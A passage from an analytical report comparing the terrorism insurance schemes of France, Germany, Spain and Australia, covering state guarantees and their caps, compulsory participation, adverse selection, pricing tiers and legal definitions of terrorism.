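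The German result also depends on how the damage is spread across clients. Suppose the €4 billion attack hits only two companies, costing each €2 billion. Extremus pays each company €1.5 billion, the limit per client, so the two together bear the remaining €1 billion and the state pays only €0.47 billion. Clients can therefore be left with uncovered losses well before the scheme reaches its overall limit.

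The German state would pay for all of a second €4 billion attack in the same year, because the first would have used up the private money. The state would then have paid €5.47 billion in total, leaving €0.51 billion of its guarantee for the rest of the year.

### What the states charge

The Australian government sets the price of its guarantee by ministerial order. The Australian Government's *Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance (Payments) Direction 2026* (2026) required ARPC to pay a A$55 million guarantee fee by 30 June 2026, along with the A$35 million for holding capital. The Act allows such charges so that the guarantee and the exemption from income tax don't give ARPC an unfair advantage over private reinsurers.

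The fee is 0.55 percent of the A$10 billion promised. It would pay for the guarantee only if an attack used the full amount less than once in about 180 years. ARPC's private reinsurance cost about four and a half times as much per dollar of cover in 2025, although losses from an attack are also more likely to reach that layer than the state's.

According to the Australian Treasury, the 2015 review that set the charge for capital also chose the A$55 million after considering two estimates. Pottinger applied the price of the top part of ARPC's private reinsurance to the whole A$10 billion, which gave around A$200 million a year. The government's own actuary started from the same price but lowered it for each further dollar of cover, since larger losses are less likely, and priced the last A$3 billion at zero.

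Pottinger's method must overprice the cover, because it treats the last dollar as being as likely to be needed as the first. Charging nothing for A$3 billion of cover may be only a small error. If an attack used all of it once in a thousand years, the average cost would be A$3 million a year. Private investors would want much more than that for tying up their money, but the review accepted that a government needn't earn a market return. A stronger complaint is that the fee has stayed at A$55 million since before the 2015 review, while property values and prices have risen.

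France also charges for its guarantee. Under the Insurance Code, as translated by French Business Law, CCR must pay the state a price fixed in their agreement. CCR in turn sets the rates it charges insurers, which should cover its costs, according to French Business Law's *Article A431-5 of the French Insurance Code*. Terrorism made up 4.6 percent of CCR's €1.878 billion turnover in 2025, or about €86 million, according to Atlas Magazine's *Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR)* (2026). Insurers pay this amount to CCR, and it is separate from the fee CCR pays the state.

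It is hard to say whether €86 million is a fair price for unlimited cover, because the average cost depends heavily on attacks larger than any so far. A small change in their assumed frequency could double that average. WTW gives the size of Germany's guarantee but not its price.

### Unlimited or capped

The French guarantee is better for policyholders because their insurers can recover the cost of a covered attack however large the total loss. In Germany, policyholders have to consider whether €8.51 billion would be enough to cover everyone's claims. September 11 cost insurers about $40 billion, and although some of that was for kinds of insurance that Extremus doesn't sell, a comparable attack on a German financial district could easily exceed the limit.

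German companies seem to have worried more about the guarantee's expiry date than its limit. StrategicRisk reported complaints about late renewals but none about the €5.98 billion limit. This is reasonable, since an expired guarantee affects every customer and lender at once, while the limit matters only in an extremely bad year. A permanent guarantee with a limit may therefore be more useful to business than a larger one that the government must renew every two years.

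The German cap is better for taxpayers. An attack costing €100 billion would cost the French state €97.2 billion and the German state €5.98 billion. Losses on that scale are conceivable because the French cover includes nuclear terrorism. After such an attack, a government would also need money for hospitals, security and people who had no insurance. An unlimited guarantee would commit it to paying the owners of insured property in full, many of them large companies, while a cap would leave it free to decide who needs the money most.

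However, the cap protects taxpayers only if the government keeps to it. Australia's guarantee for cyclones is limited to A$10 billion a year, but the minister must by law raise the limit if ARPC warns that it won't be enough. The World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes (2026) therefore lists an "additional unquantifiable guarantee" on top of the A$10 billion. Parliament made no such promise to terrorism victims, but a government might find it hard to tell them that their claims will be cut by 14 percent when cyclone victims would be paid in full. If the government would pay terrorism victims in full anyway, it would do better to say so in advance and charge for it.

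Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else will bear the loss, is a weak reason to cap a guarantee, although it is the usual objection to unlimited cover. A factory owner deciding whether to pay for better gates is unlikely to think about the small chance that an attack on the factory will also push the whole country's losses above €8.51 billion. When everyone's claims are cut by the same percentage, an owner with good gates loses the same share of a claim as an owner with none.

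A cap on the state guarantee doesn't make insurers more careful either. Losses above the German limit fall on policyholders, while Extremus and its reinsurers pay the same €2.53 billion whether the attack costs €9 billion or €90 billion. French insurers likewise have nothing more to lose above €2.8 billion. A government would have to make insurers pay more of the loss before the state contributes to give them more reason to avoid concentrating their policies in one district.

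The guarantee seems to influence how much private cover a scheme buys, since ARPC cited it as one reason for cutting its reinsurance for 2026. This creates moral hazard for the Australian government, because ARPC saves on premiums while the government becomes slightly more likely to have to pay under the guarantee. The minister has the power to address this directly by ordering ARPC to buy a given amount of reinsurance.

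## Who must take part

A government can make terrorism insurance compulsory in three ways. It can require property owners to buy the cover, require insurers to include it in the policies they sell, or require insurers to cede the risk to the scheme. These requirements have quite different effects, but people often call a scheme "compulsory" without saying which they mean.

When a customer must buy terrorism cover but insurers don't have to sell it, the price can rise steeply. Before September 2001, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover, according to Michel-Kerjan and Pedell (2006), in *How Does the Corporate World Cope with Mega-Terrorism?* Afterwards insurers offered it only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million a year. The airport paid this price, about 275 times as much per dollar of cover, because it couldn't operate without insurance. French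 insurers had the opposite problem in autumn 2001, since they had to include terrorism cover that they could no longer reinsure.

| | Must the owner buy terrorism cover? | Must the insurer include it? | Must the insurer cede the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No, but it comes with fire insurance | Yes | Large risks: yes, for most insurers. Smaller risks: no |
| Germany | No | No | No |
| Spain | No, but it comes with most property policies | No, the Consorcio provides it | No, but the insurer must collect the surcharge |
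| Australia | No, but it comes with most commercial property policies | Yes, once the minister declares an incident | No |

### France and Australia: the duty falls on insurers

A French company that insures its factory against fire also gets terrorism cover, according to French Business Law's translation of *Article L126-2 of the French Insurance Code*. The terrorism cover has the same limit and deductible as the fire cover, and includes business interruption if the policy does. Any clause to the contrary has no effect. French Business Law's *Article L126-3 of the French Insurance Code* requires insurers to write the cover into the contract.

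*Amendement N° 117 (2ème rect.)* (Mariani, 2005) proposed a new wording of the duty during the debate on a counterterrorism bill. GAREAT says that from 2005 the duty applied whatever methods the terrorists used, including nuclear and chemical ones. As a result, GAREAT opened its section for smaller properties.

Large companies can opt out of part of the cover. Article R126-2 of the French Insurance Code allows their policies to set a lower limit for terrorism than for fire, as long as the terrorism limit is at least 20 percent of the fire limit and at least €20 million. A company with €300 million of fire cover could reduce its terrorism cover to €60 million, but one with €50 million could reduce it only to €20 million.

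Members of France Assureurs must cede every property risk of €20 million or more to GAREAT, and so must any other insurer that wants the state's unlimited guarantee. The guarantee attracts some insurers that don't have to join. *Terrorism Risk Coverage in the Post-9/11 Era* (Michel-Kerjan and Pedell, 2005) reports that in 2004 nearly 70 companies were required to belong to GAREAT and nearly 35 others had chosen to join. About 95 percent of large risks now go to the pool, according to WTW.

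Insurers can choose whether to cede smaller properties to GAREAT, and they cede only about 14 percent of them. They can usually include these risks in their ordinary reinsurance instead. A small insurer may still have reason to use GAREAT, because since 2013 the state's guarantee for smaller properties has applied only above a threshold of €20 million per insurer. GAREAT can group several insurers so that they reach the threshold together.

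Small French businesses have the same terrorism cover whether or not their insurers belong to the pool, so the 14 percent figure doesn't mean that 86 percent of them lack it. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell put French coverage at 100 percent of firms, which is right for firms that have fire insurance.

Australia overrides terrorism exclusions in insurance policies for commercial and industrial buildings, construction sites, some high-value apartment and mixed-use buildings, and farms with business interruption cover. The rule does not apply to most homes.

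Insurers can keep the resulting risk, buy private reinsurance or cede the risk to ARPC. Almost all commercial property insurers choose ARPC, which caps their losses. If a declared incident cost a large insurer A$600 million, the insurer would bear at most A$12.5 million with ARPC's reinsurance. If it had kept the risk, it would owe the whole amount and wouldn't benefit from the minister's power to cut claims after a very large attack.

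### Why Spain has almost no private market

Spanish owners don't have to insure their property unless they have a mortgage. If they do insure it, most kinds of policy carry the surcharge and automatically include the Consorcio's cover. By December 2021 almost 59 million properties had this cover, with a total insured value of €6.17 trillion, according to UNFCCC's *Coverage of Extraordinary Risks Arising from Climate Change*. The private insurer keeps 5 percent of the surcharge for its handling costs.

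Automatic cover only helps people who have a policy. The trains that terrorists bombed in Madrid in March 2004 were uninsured, so the Consorcio owed nothing for the damage to them. Private insurers can also turn customers down, and an owner who can't find an insurer to write a fire policy doesn't get the Consorcio clause that would come with it.

The law allows private insurers to cover terrorism and the other extraordinary risks themselves, but hardly any do, because the customer owes the surcharge anyway. Suppose a factory owner pays a surcharge of €1,000 and a private insurer could cover the same risks for €400. Accepting the offer would raise the owner's bill to €1,400 without insuring the owner twice, because the Consorcio doesn't cover any risk that the private insurer has expressly taken on.

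Private schools survive, even though parents who use them still pay taxes for state schools, because some parents think they are much better. A private insurer would find it hard to offer terrorism cover much better than the Consorcio's, which already covers the same amounts, on the same conditions, as the policy it is attached to. An insurer could in principle cover losses that the Consorcio leaves out, such as those a firm suffers when an attack closes its supplier, but that market is much smaller.

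The rule protects the Consorcio. The surcharge doesn't depend on how exposed each property is, so if owners could avoid it by insuring elsewhere, private insurers would charge less to cover the safest properties and leave the Consorcio with the rest. But the rule also prevents anyone from finding out whether private insurers could provide the cover more cheaply.

### Weak demand in Germany

German law does not require companies to buy terrorism cover, or insurers to include it in their policies or cede it, although some lenders insist that borrowers have it. Extremus therefore had to persuade companies to pay extra for cover that had come free with their property insurance until 2001.

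Extremus collected much less in premiums than its founders had hoped. Insurance Journal reported in September 2002 that it needed about €300 million in premiums to cover its costs and begin operating. DW's *Terror Insurance Slow to Catch on in Germany* (2004) put the original forecast at €300 million, possibly rising to €500 million in later years, compared with the roughly €100 million Extremus took in 2003. Business Insurance's *German companies shy away from terror cover take up* (2006) put premium income at about €65 million.

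Michel-Kerjan and Pedell (2005) used data from Extremus to estimate that only about 2.5 percent of eligible German firms had bought its cover by August 2004. The company had 1,013 contracts, and about 40,000 firms were large enough to qualify. The number of customers grew slowly, to 1,070 by July 2005, according to Insurance Journal.

The 2.5 percent figure slightly understates demand. It counts large and medium-sized companies equally, though the largest were much more likely to buy. A 2003 survey found that 13 of the 30 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, had contracts with Extremus. Some other firms had terrorism cover from ordinary insurers, usually with low limits. But even if several times as many firms had been covered, most large German firms would have had no cover.

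More recent sources suggest growth but give no comparable take-up figure. DW's *The business of terrorism insurance* (2017) reported that demand had risen after the 2015 Paris attacks. Stapf says Extremus has grown steadily since 2017 and its premium income is the highest in 20 years.

Some of Extremus's early weakness came from the terms of its policy. It covered only sites in Germany, so a multinational needed another policy for its foreign factories. A customer had to insure all its German sites or none, which put off companies worried only about their headquarters. The policy also excluded nuclear, biological and chemical attacks.

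Price probably mattered too. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell found in 2006 that American companies paid less than half as much as German ones for roughly comparable cover. In the United States, insurers have to offer terrorism cover but customers can refuse it. In a survey by the broker Marsh, 46 percent of businesses and government bodies renewing their property insurance in the second quarter of 2004 bought it. Marsh's clients may not be typical of American firms, but the difference from Germany's 2.5 percent is too large for that to explain much of it. Voluntary cover can evidently reach a much larger share of firms than it did in Germany.

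Many firms didn't expect an attack. A broker surveyed 100 clients in the New York area in autumn 2003, two years after the attack on the World Trade Center. Of those without terrorism cover, 66 percent said the main reason was that they didn't see themselves as a target, and only 17 percent said it was the cost. German managers had less reason than New Yorkers to expect an attack.

### Adverse selection

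Adverse selection is the tendency of those most at risk to buy insurance while those least at risk stay out. It can shrink a voluntary scheme even if every customer wants cover at a fair price.

Suppose a scheme offers terrorism cover to the owners of 100 buildings at a single price. The buildings are 60 warehouses with expected claims of €1,000 each a year, 30 offices with €5,000 each, and 10 towers with €30,000 each. The scheme has no expenses and charges just enough to pay the average year's claims. Owners dislike risk, so each will pay up to twice the expected claims on their own building.

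If everyone buys, expected claims are €510,000 and the price is €5,100. Warehouse owners will pay no more than €2,000, so they leave. The offices and towers that remain have higher average claims, so the price must rise to €11,250. The office owners then leave too, because their limit is €10,000.

| Who buys | Number of buildings | Expected claims a year | Price per building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | €510,000 | €5,100 |
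| Offices and towers | 40 | €450,000 | €11,250 |
| Towers only | 10 | €300,000 | €30,000 |

The scheme is left insuring a tenth of the buildings at nearly six times the original price. The 90 owners who left would all have bought cover priced for their own risk. The ten remaining towers are also a riskier group to insure than the original 100 buildings, since they may well stand in the same financial district.

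Compulsory insurance prevents this. If all 100 owners have to buy, the price stays at €5,100 and everyone has cover. But each warehouse owner then pays €4,100 a year more than the building's expected claims, and nearly all of that extra money reduces the price for the towers.

Charging each group according to its risk would also work, and nobody would need to be forced, because all 100 owners would buy at their group's price of €1,000, €5,000 or €30,000. Such prices are hard to set for terrorism because a scheme can tell that a tower is riskier than a warehouse but has little idea whether it is five or fifty times riskier.

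### Testing it against the four countries

Germany is the best place to look for adverse selection, because its firms can buy fire insurance without terrorism cover. At first, Extremus also ignored its customers' location and industry when setting prices, as in the example. Its early customers look rather like the towers. DW reported in 2004 that they came mostly from construction and the airline industry, and that Extremus insured airports and high-rises.

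However, Extremus kept its prices unchanged in its early years and saved money by buying less reinsurance, according to *Corporate Management of Highly Dynamic Risks* by Thomann, Pascalau and von der Schulenburg. In March 2004 it cut one layer of private cover from €1.5 billion to €0.5 billion, and the state reduced its layer from €10 billion to €8 billion. These cuts left the remaining customers with €3 billion less cover behind their policies.

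The companies that left Extremus weren't obviously the safest ones either. Between 2003 and August 2004, the value of the property Extremus insured fell from €653 billion to €365 billion, while the number of contracts barely changed. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell conclude that Extremus had lost a few customers with property worth far more than its limit of €1.5 billion per client. A company with €25 billion of property could insure only 6 percent of it. Poor value explains such departures at least as well as low risk does. Germany has also had too few large attacks for anyone to check whether Extremus's customers are in more danger than other firms.

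Michel-Kerjan and Pedell think that adverse selection in terrorism insurance differs from the textbook kind, in which customers know something the insurer doesn't. Neither side knows much about the chance of an attack, so the firms that buy are the ones that feel most at risk. A version of *Corporate Management of Highly Dynamic Risks* that uses data on every terrorism policy sold in Germany supports this view, finding that recent attacks strongly determine demand.

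The drop in premiums in 2004, the year of the Madrid bombings, does not necessarily contradict that finding. German companies arrange most of their insurance in the autumn, so many had settled their 2004 cover before the bombings in March.

If fear drives demand, a voluntary scheme has a problem with when customers buy cover as well as with which customers buy it. Firms drop their cover in quiet years, when the scheme should be building up money, and come back after an attack, when reinsurance is most expensive. Spain's compulsory surcharge brings in money in both periods.

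Price rises may not drive buyers out as fast as in the warehouse example. Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2010), in *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, studied 1,808 large American corporations and found that their demand for terrorism cover was less sensitive to price than their demand for ordinary property insurance. This makes a full collapse less likely and suggests that higher prices alone can't account for Germany's much lower take-up.

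The theory can't be tested in the same way in France and Spain, because property owners there can't normally drop terrorism cover and keep the rest of the policy. But without the duty to cede, French insurers could still choose which risks to pass to GAREAT, for example by ceding Paris towers and keeping rural factories. WTW says one purpose of the duty is to prevent this.

Australia does not require insurers to cede risks to ARPC, but nearly all of them join the scheme. They sign a treaty with ARPC, a kind of contract that normally covers a whole class of policies, so it is hard for them to pass on only the worst risks. Britain's Pool Re has a similar safeguard, in that insurers can choose whether to join but members must cede all the terrorism risks that the pool accepts.

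Membership is also optional in Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria, where at least 95 percent of insurers belong to the pool. Insurers generally want to pass this risk on, so governments seem to have little need to force them to join. Property owners are much more willing to go without insurance.

### The case for voluntary cover

Some companies have good reason to go without terrorism insurance. If a listed company loses a factory, the loss falls on thousands of shareholders, most of whom also own shares in many other companies. They have already spread the risk and may not want the company to pay an insurer to spread it again. Requiring such a company to buy cover costs its shareholders money and gives them little in return, although its lenders and employees may still want it insured.

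Voluntary cover also leaves room for private insurers and gives them a reason to improve. Extremus added several kinds of cover in 2017, including one for profits a business loses because of a terrorist threat, and it now varies its prices by location and type of risk. In 2026 it left new policies under €50 million to ordinary insurers. The operators of a compulsory scheme have less need to find out what their customers want. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell suggest that the French duty to cede may crowd out private solutions. The German finance ministry decided against compulsory insurance in its review.

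But firms may be going without insurance because they expect the taxpayer to rescue them. According to Schneibel's *Terror insurance*, Heike Trilovszky of Munich Re suggested that many were thinking "someone will step up, possibly the government". Munich Re part-owns Extremus and had an interest in more companies buying Extremus's cover, but the suspicion is reasonable because a government would find it very hard to let a large employer fail after a terrorist attack.

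If the government would rescue uninsured firms, they have free cover while their insured competitors pay for theirs. This seems a better reason for compulsion than adverse selection, which a scheme can reduce by varying its prices. France's rule for large companies partly addresses both problems. They can give up as much as 80 percent of their terrorism cover and bear that risk themselves, but any factory they insure against fire must have some terrorism cover.

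## How prices are set

ARPC and GAREAT charge insurers a percentage of the ordinary premium on each policy. The Consorcio charges policyholders a percentage of the value they insure. Extremus quotes its own prices, as other insurance companies do.

| Scheme | Who sets the price | What the charge is worked out from | What makes it vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPC | A government minister | The insurer's premium | Postcode, in three tiers |
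| GAREAT | GAREAT | The insurer's premium | Sum insured, or type of risk for smaller properties |
| Extremus | Extremus | Its own tariff | Risk class and location |
| The Consorcio | The Consorcio, with its regulator's approval | The sum insured | Type of property |

Australian and French insurers set their own prices for terrorism cover, so a customer may pay more or less than the insurer pays the scheme.

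### Australia's three tiers

The minister sets ARPC's prices by written order. Under the Australian Government's *Terrorism Insurance (Premiums) Direction 2019* (2020), ARPC charges an insurer 16 percent of the premium for property in a Tier A postcode, 5.3 percent in Tier B and 2.6 percent in Tier C. The Australian Government (2016) explained that the tiers follow population. Tier A is the central business districts of cities with more than a million people. Tier B is the other urban areas of the state capitals, along with cities of more than 100,000 people, and Tier C is everywhere else. On a policy with a premium of A$100,000, the insurer pays ARPC these amounts:

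| Tier | Example | Rate | ARPC's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Central Sydney | 16% | A$16,000 |
| B | Canberra | 5.3% | A$5,300 |
| C | A small country town | 2.6% | A$2,600 |

The same rates apply to property damage and business interruption. ARPC charges nothing for reinsuring a property owner's liability to other people.

Under the direction, the base is the insurer's gross written premium less refunds, goods and services tax, stamp duty and fire services levies. WTW and Insurance Business both describe it simply as gross written premium. If a customer in central Sydney pays A$125,000, of which A$25,000 is taxes and levies, ARPC charges A$16,000 rather than A$20,000. When an insurer packages property cover with something the scheme doesn't reinsure, such as motor insurance, and prices each part separately, ARPC takes its percentage of the property premium only.

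Population is a crude guide to where terrorists will strike. Canberra, the seat of the national government, has no Tier A postcodes. Ministers have declared three incidents under the Act. Two were in Tier A, in central Sydney and central Perth, and the third was at Bondi Beach, in Tier B. Tier A has only twelve postcodes, so the government was probably right that city centres are more dangerous. The rates imply that they are roughly six times as dangerous as the countryside, but three incidents are too few to test that ratio.

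The government updated the postcode lists in July 2026, six months later than it first planned. Insurance Business counted thirty postcodes at the edges of growing cities that moved from Tier C to Tier B, and seven that moved the other way. The rates for each tier stayed the same, as ARPC's *Updated Postcodes for Terrorism Insurance Premiums* (2025) confirmed. In the thirty postcodes, the charge on a A$100,000 premium rose from A$2,600 to A$5,300, although the threat of terrorism there is unlikely to have doubled.

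Charging a percentage of the premium also makes the price of terrorism cover depend on risks unrelated to terrorism. Suppose two identical offices stand in central Brisbane, but one is on lower ground and its insurer charges A$150,000 instead of A$100,000 because of the flood risk. ARPC charges A$24,000 for the office on lower ground and A$16,000 for the other. ARPC's income also rises whenever storms push up the price of property insurance across the country.

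### France's rates by size

GAREAT explains that its rates for large risks depend on the sum insured and apply to the property damage premium. Nuclear sites pay a single rate whatever their size. For smaller properties, the rate depends on the category of risk. GAREAT's explanation gives no percentages, but GAREAT (2011) set out the rates it charged for large risks at the time:

| Sum insured | Share of the property premium |
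|---|---|
| €20 million to under €50 million | 12% |
| €50 million or more | 18% |
| Nuclear risks of any size | 24% |

The average came to 15 percent of the property premium, or about 0.011 percent of the sum insured, which is €11,000 a year for every €100 million of property. Atlas Magazine's *Gareat, evolution of reinsurance rates* (2013) reports that GAREAT changed its rates in January 2014 at the request of AMRAE, the risk managers' association. The 2011 percentages are therefore out of date, but GAREAT still uses the same method.

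The bands created a jump in the charge at €50 million. The insurer of a factory covered for €49 million, with a premium of €70,000, would have paid a charge of €8,400. If the owner added a €1 million machine and the premium hardly changed, the charge would have risen to €12,600.

The amount an insurer paid GAREAT did not depend on where the insured property was. AMRAE's *GAREAT* (2019), a note written around the end of 2009, gives the example of a chemical plant insured for €20 million. Its insurer paid the same whether the plant stood in the middle of the Lyon region's chemical industry, which might attract terrorists, or in open country. AMRAE points out that safer areas were subsidising more exposed ones.

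Large companies could get a small discount on GAREAT's charge by accepting a lower limit for terrorism than for fire. The percentage discount was a quarter of the percentage of cover they gave up. Suppose a company insured a factory for €70 million, with a premium of €100,000 and a GAREAT charge of €18,000. Cutting its terrorism cover to €20 million would remove 71 percent of the cover and reduce the charge by about 18 percent, or €3,200. In its version of this example, AMRAE calculates a 15 percent discount because it uses €50 million in the formula instead of €70 million.

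AMRAE calls the saving derisory, and GAREAT advised policyholders against taking it. The discount may still have been fair, because most attacks do far less than €20 million of damage to any one site, so the company kept the part of the cover it was most likely to need. AMRAE's complaint about policies shared by several insurers is stronger. If one insurer covered the first €25 million of the factory and another covered the next €45 million, the second still had to collect GAREAT's charge from the customer, even though it would never pay a terrorism claim.

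### Extremus's own tariff

Extremus's rates differ by risk class and location, and WTW gives no current figures. In 2003 the company collected just over €100 million in premiums and insured property worth €653 billion, an average of about €15,000 for every €100 million of property (0.15 per mille).

The Extremus price was about 40 percent higher than GAREAT's 2011 average, and German customers got less cover because of the €1.5 billion limit per client. The comparison is inexact because German customers paid the Extremus price themselves, whereas the French figure is what insurers paid GAREAT, and insurers may have charged their customers more.

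Extremus has more reason than the other schemes to match prices to risk, because it is the most exposed to adverse selection.

### Spain's flat surcharge

The Consorcio's surcharge is a fixed share of the sum insured for each type of property. The rate is the same throughout Spain and covers every extraordinary risk, from bombs to earthquakes. *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover* gives the rate for housing in October 2025 as 0.07 per mille. The owner of a home insured for €200,000 pays €14 a year, whether the home is beside a river or on a hill.

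The Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros's current rates date from July 2018, and its paper *The new rate for extraordinary risks* explains the revision. Before then, the rate was 0.21 per mille for factories and 0.18 for shops and other simple businesses. The Consorcio merged the two groups and found that nobody would pay more than before. The shops' old rate was too low to cover their claims, so the merged group's rate is presumably 0.18 per mille. The owner of a factory insured for €20 million would then pay €3,600 a year, down from €4,200. The owner of a private car pays a flat €2.10.

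Covering a Spanish factory against terrorism, floods, earthquakes and riots together costs only slightly more than the average German customer paid for terrorism cover alone in 2003. The Consorcio can charge so little partly because it collects premiums on almost every insured property, including millions that will never flood.

The Consorcio works out a rate in three steps. It divides the average yearly claims for a type of property by the total value insured, which gives what it calls the pure premium. It then adds a margin for disasters that the claims record barely includes, such as a large earthquake. Finally, it divides the result by one minus the share of the price that covers expenses. In an invented example for the €200,000 home, average claims are €8 a year, the margin is €4.60 and expenses are 10 percent of the price. The surcharge is then €12.60 divided by 0.9, which is €14.

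The margin had turned out to be generous by 2018. The Consorcio's average combined ratio for property damage from 1987 to 2016 was 63 percent. A combined ratio normally measures an insurer's claims and expenses as a share of its premiums, but the Consorcio's seems to leave out expenses, because each year's figure matches claims alone divided by surcharges. In 1987, for instance, it paid €446 million of claims on €145 million of surcharges and reported 308 percent. Over the thirty years, then, about €63 of every €100 it collected went on claims, and the other €37 went on expenses, tax and the reserve.

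Injury cover had an even larger surplus, with a combined ratio of 25 percent, and the Consorcio cut its rate by 40 percent. Someone with €100,000 of life insurance now pays 30 cents a year for this cover instead of 50.

The Consorcio was still losing money on some groups. Roads, bridges and other civil works had paid 0.6 percent of the surcharges and received 3 percent of the claims, and offices had paid 1.1 percent and received 2.2 percent. If these are shares of the same totals as the 63 percent, offices received about €126 for every €100 they paid in, and civil works received more than €300. The Consorcio did not change either rate because the groups were too small to matter much.

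The main purpose of the revision was to slow the growth of the reserve. The Consorcio expected to lose 13 percent of its surcharge income, or €95 million a year at 2017 levels. It had already cut its rates by an average of 15 percent in 2008, and its rate for motor vehicles by 40 percent in 2016.

The Valencia floods came six years after the 2018 revision. By then the rate cut had cost the Consorcio about €600 million, an eighth of what the floods cost it. Keeping the old rates would have left the reserve a little larger, but every policyholder would have paid more to prepare for a disaster that might have been decades away. The reserve did cover the floods, so the cut looks reasonable even in hindsight.

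### Why a claims record isn't enough for terrorism

Actuaries usually price insurance as the Consorcio does, by starting from past claims and adding a margin. They can estimate the average flood claims in Spain fairly well from thirty years of records, but they can learn little about terrorism risk from the same period if it contains no large attack.

ARPC's terrorism pool hasn't paid a claim in its 23 years. If Australia could expect a large attack once every 300 years on average, the chance of 23 years without one would be about 93 percent. If it could expect one every 30 years, the chance would still be 46 percent. The claim-free record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower attack rate, although the fair price at the higher rate is ten times as high. Even if attacks came every eight years on average, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of having none in 23 years.

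Terrorists also change their targets. Stapf told WTW that left-wing attacks on German energy and transport networks have become more common. Arsonists attacked Berlin's power supply in September 2025 and again in January 2026, both times cutting off electricity to households and businesses for days. An insurer that had based its prices on the 2001 attacks would have charged the most for towers and airports, and might have given little weight to the risk to power cables.

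Setting Australia's tiers requires little more than a rough ranking of places by risk, but that ranking doesn't show how much money the scheme should collect in total.

Spain's Consorcio doesn't price terrorism separately. It charges a single rate for all the perils it covers, and floods make up most of its claims, so even if its allowance for terrorism is wrong by a factor of five, the total may hardly change. This is an advantage of covering many perils, but it also means that nobody can tell how much Spaniards are paying for terrorism cover.

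### What the prices achieve

A scheme can set prices to cover expected losses, build up a reserve, and reward owners who make their buildings safer. To cover expected losses, it needs an estimate of the average loss. To build a reserve, it must charge more than that estimate in most years, and to reward safety, it must charge different prices for different buildings.

Spain's price is based on thirty years of claims, and the surplus goes into the reserve. The Consorcio can cut the rates when it thinks the reserve is growing faster than necessary.

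ARPC's premiums serve mainly to raise money. WTW puts them at A$413 million as of June 2025. Retrocession and the government's fees cost about A$150 million a year, which leaves about A$260 million for running costs and the reserve. Whether that is too much depends on how often large attacks happen, which nobody knows.

GAREAT returns its surplus to its member insurers, so its premiums don't build up a common reserve. A high rate therefore costs the members as a group relatively little, provided they can pass it on to their customers. This may be why the push for new rates came from AMRAE, which represents corporate customers.

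None of the four schemes rewards prevention much. A Spanish factory owner who puts up flood barriers or security gates still pays the same surcharge. A French or Australian owner who installs sprinklers may get a lower fire premium, which also lowers the scheme's charge to the insurer. If the charge is 18 percent of the premium, a €10,000 cut in the premium lowers it by €1,800. Security guards and blast-resistant windows do little against ordinary fires, so they probably don't reduce the premium or the charge.

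Insurers could offer discounts for security themselves, but they have little reason to. A French insurer that did so would still pay GAREAT the full rate, and its share of the pool's losses depends on how much premium it cedes, not on how safe its customers are. An Australian insurer has slightly more reason, because it pays the first part of its own customers' losses before ARPC contributes.

Extremus is in the best position to reward prevention, because it sells terrorism cover directly and can inspect what it insures. But the two pricing factors WTW mentions, risk class and location, are mostly fixed once a building is standing. Pricing by these factors might influence where a company builds next, though it gives the owner of an existing building no reason to hire guards.

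In its *Terrorism Insurance Act Review 2018* (2019), the Australian Treasury asked whether prices could "recognise and reward risk mitigation". The review recommended leaving prices as they were, and the government accepted that recommendation (Australian Treasury, 2018).

Only an implausibly large discount would have led many more owners to protect their buildings. Suppose the owner of an office tower in central Sydney could halve the expected damage from terrorism by spending A$200,000 on bollards and stronger glass. ARPC charges A$16,000 a year on a A$100,000 premium, so the fair discount would be A$8,000 a year, and the work would take 25 years to pay for itself. Owners who install bollards do so to protect the people inside, or because the police or tenants ask for them.

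### Solidarity or incentives

The argument for charging everyone the same rate is that terrorists are attacking the country and choose a building because it is a convenient target. The owner of an office near the parliament did nothing to provoke them, and the whole country benefits from having a parliament. AMRAE describes France's choice to ignore location as an expression of national solidarity in the face of catastrophe, and notes that some other countries have rejected the idea.

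One objection to flat rates is that they are unfair. The owner of a small factory in the countryside helps pay to insure a bank's headquarters in Paris, and it isn't obvious why the bank needs the help. Another is that they remove a reason to avoid danger. If an exposed site costs no more to insure than a safe one, companies will build on exposed sites a little more often.

For terrorism, the solidarity argument seems stronger. A discount gives owners only a small incentive, as the bollards example suggests, and it might only reward them for diverting the attacker to a neighbour. The unfairness to country factories is real, but a simple system of three tiers like Australia's removes most of it.

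Engineers can map flood risk, and building a house on higher ground reduces the total damage, whereas terrorists may respond to a well-protected target by attacking another. Suppose two Spanish homes are each insured for €200,000, and one can expect €200 of flood damage a year and the other €2. Both owners pay €14. A developer who builds on the flood plain saves money on land and passes nearly all the extra risk to other policyholders.

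Charging the exposed home its full €200 would also cause problems. The family may have bought it before anyone mapped the flood risk, and if the price made them drop their insurance, they would lose their fire cover too. Spain could avoid most of these problems by charging higher rates only for new buildings on flood plains and keeping one rate for terrorism and for existing homes. But the Consorcio would then have to split a tariff that it has kept uniform across the country since first revising it, and simplicity was one of its aims for the tariff in 2018.

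## What triggers a payment and what is left out

Terrorism cover in all four countries depends on why someone caused the damage. A fire insurer normally pays for a burnt warehouse whether the cause was a faulty cable or a careless smoker. But before the owner can claim for terrorism, someone has to decide who set the fire and what they hoped to achieve, which the police may not know for months.

### Four definitions of terrorism

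German insurers agreed on a common definition of terrorism after the 2001 attacks. According to WTW, it covers acts committed for political, religious, ethnic or ideological purposes that are likely to frighten at least part of the population and thereby influence a government.

Australia takes its definition of terrorism from criminal law. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Criminal Code Amendment (State Sponsors of Terrorism) Bill 2025* (2025), the attacker must cause or threaten serious harm to people, property, public safety or an electronic system. The attacker must also intend to advance a political, religious or ideological cause, and to coerce a government or intimidate the public. Protests and strikes don't count unless the people involved intend to kill or seriously injure someone, or to put lives or public safety at risk.

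Spain and France also rely on their criminal codes, but neither code requires a political or religious cause. In Spain, the attackers need only aim to overthrow the constitutional order, severely destabilise public institutions or the economy, seriously disturb the peace, or create a state of terror in part of the population. Article 421-1 of the French Criminal Code lists offences that become terrorism when they are part of an undertaking to seriously disturb public order through intimidation or terror.

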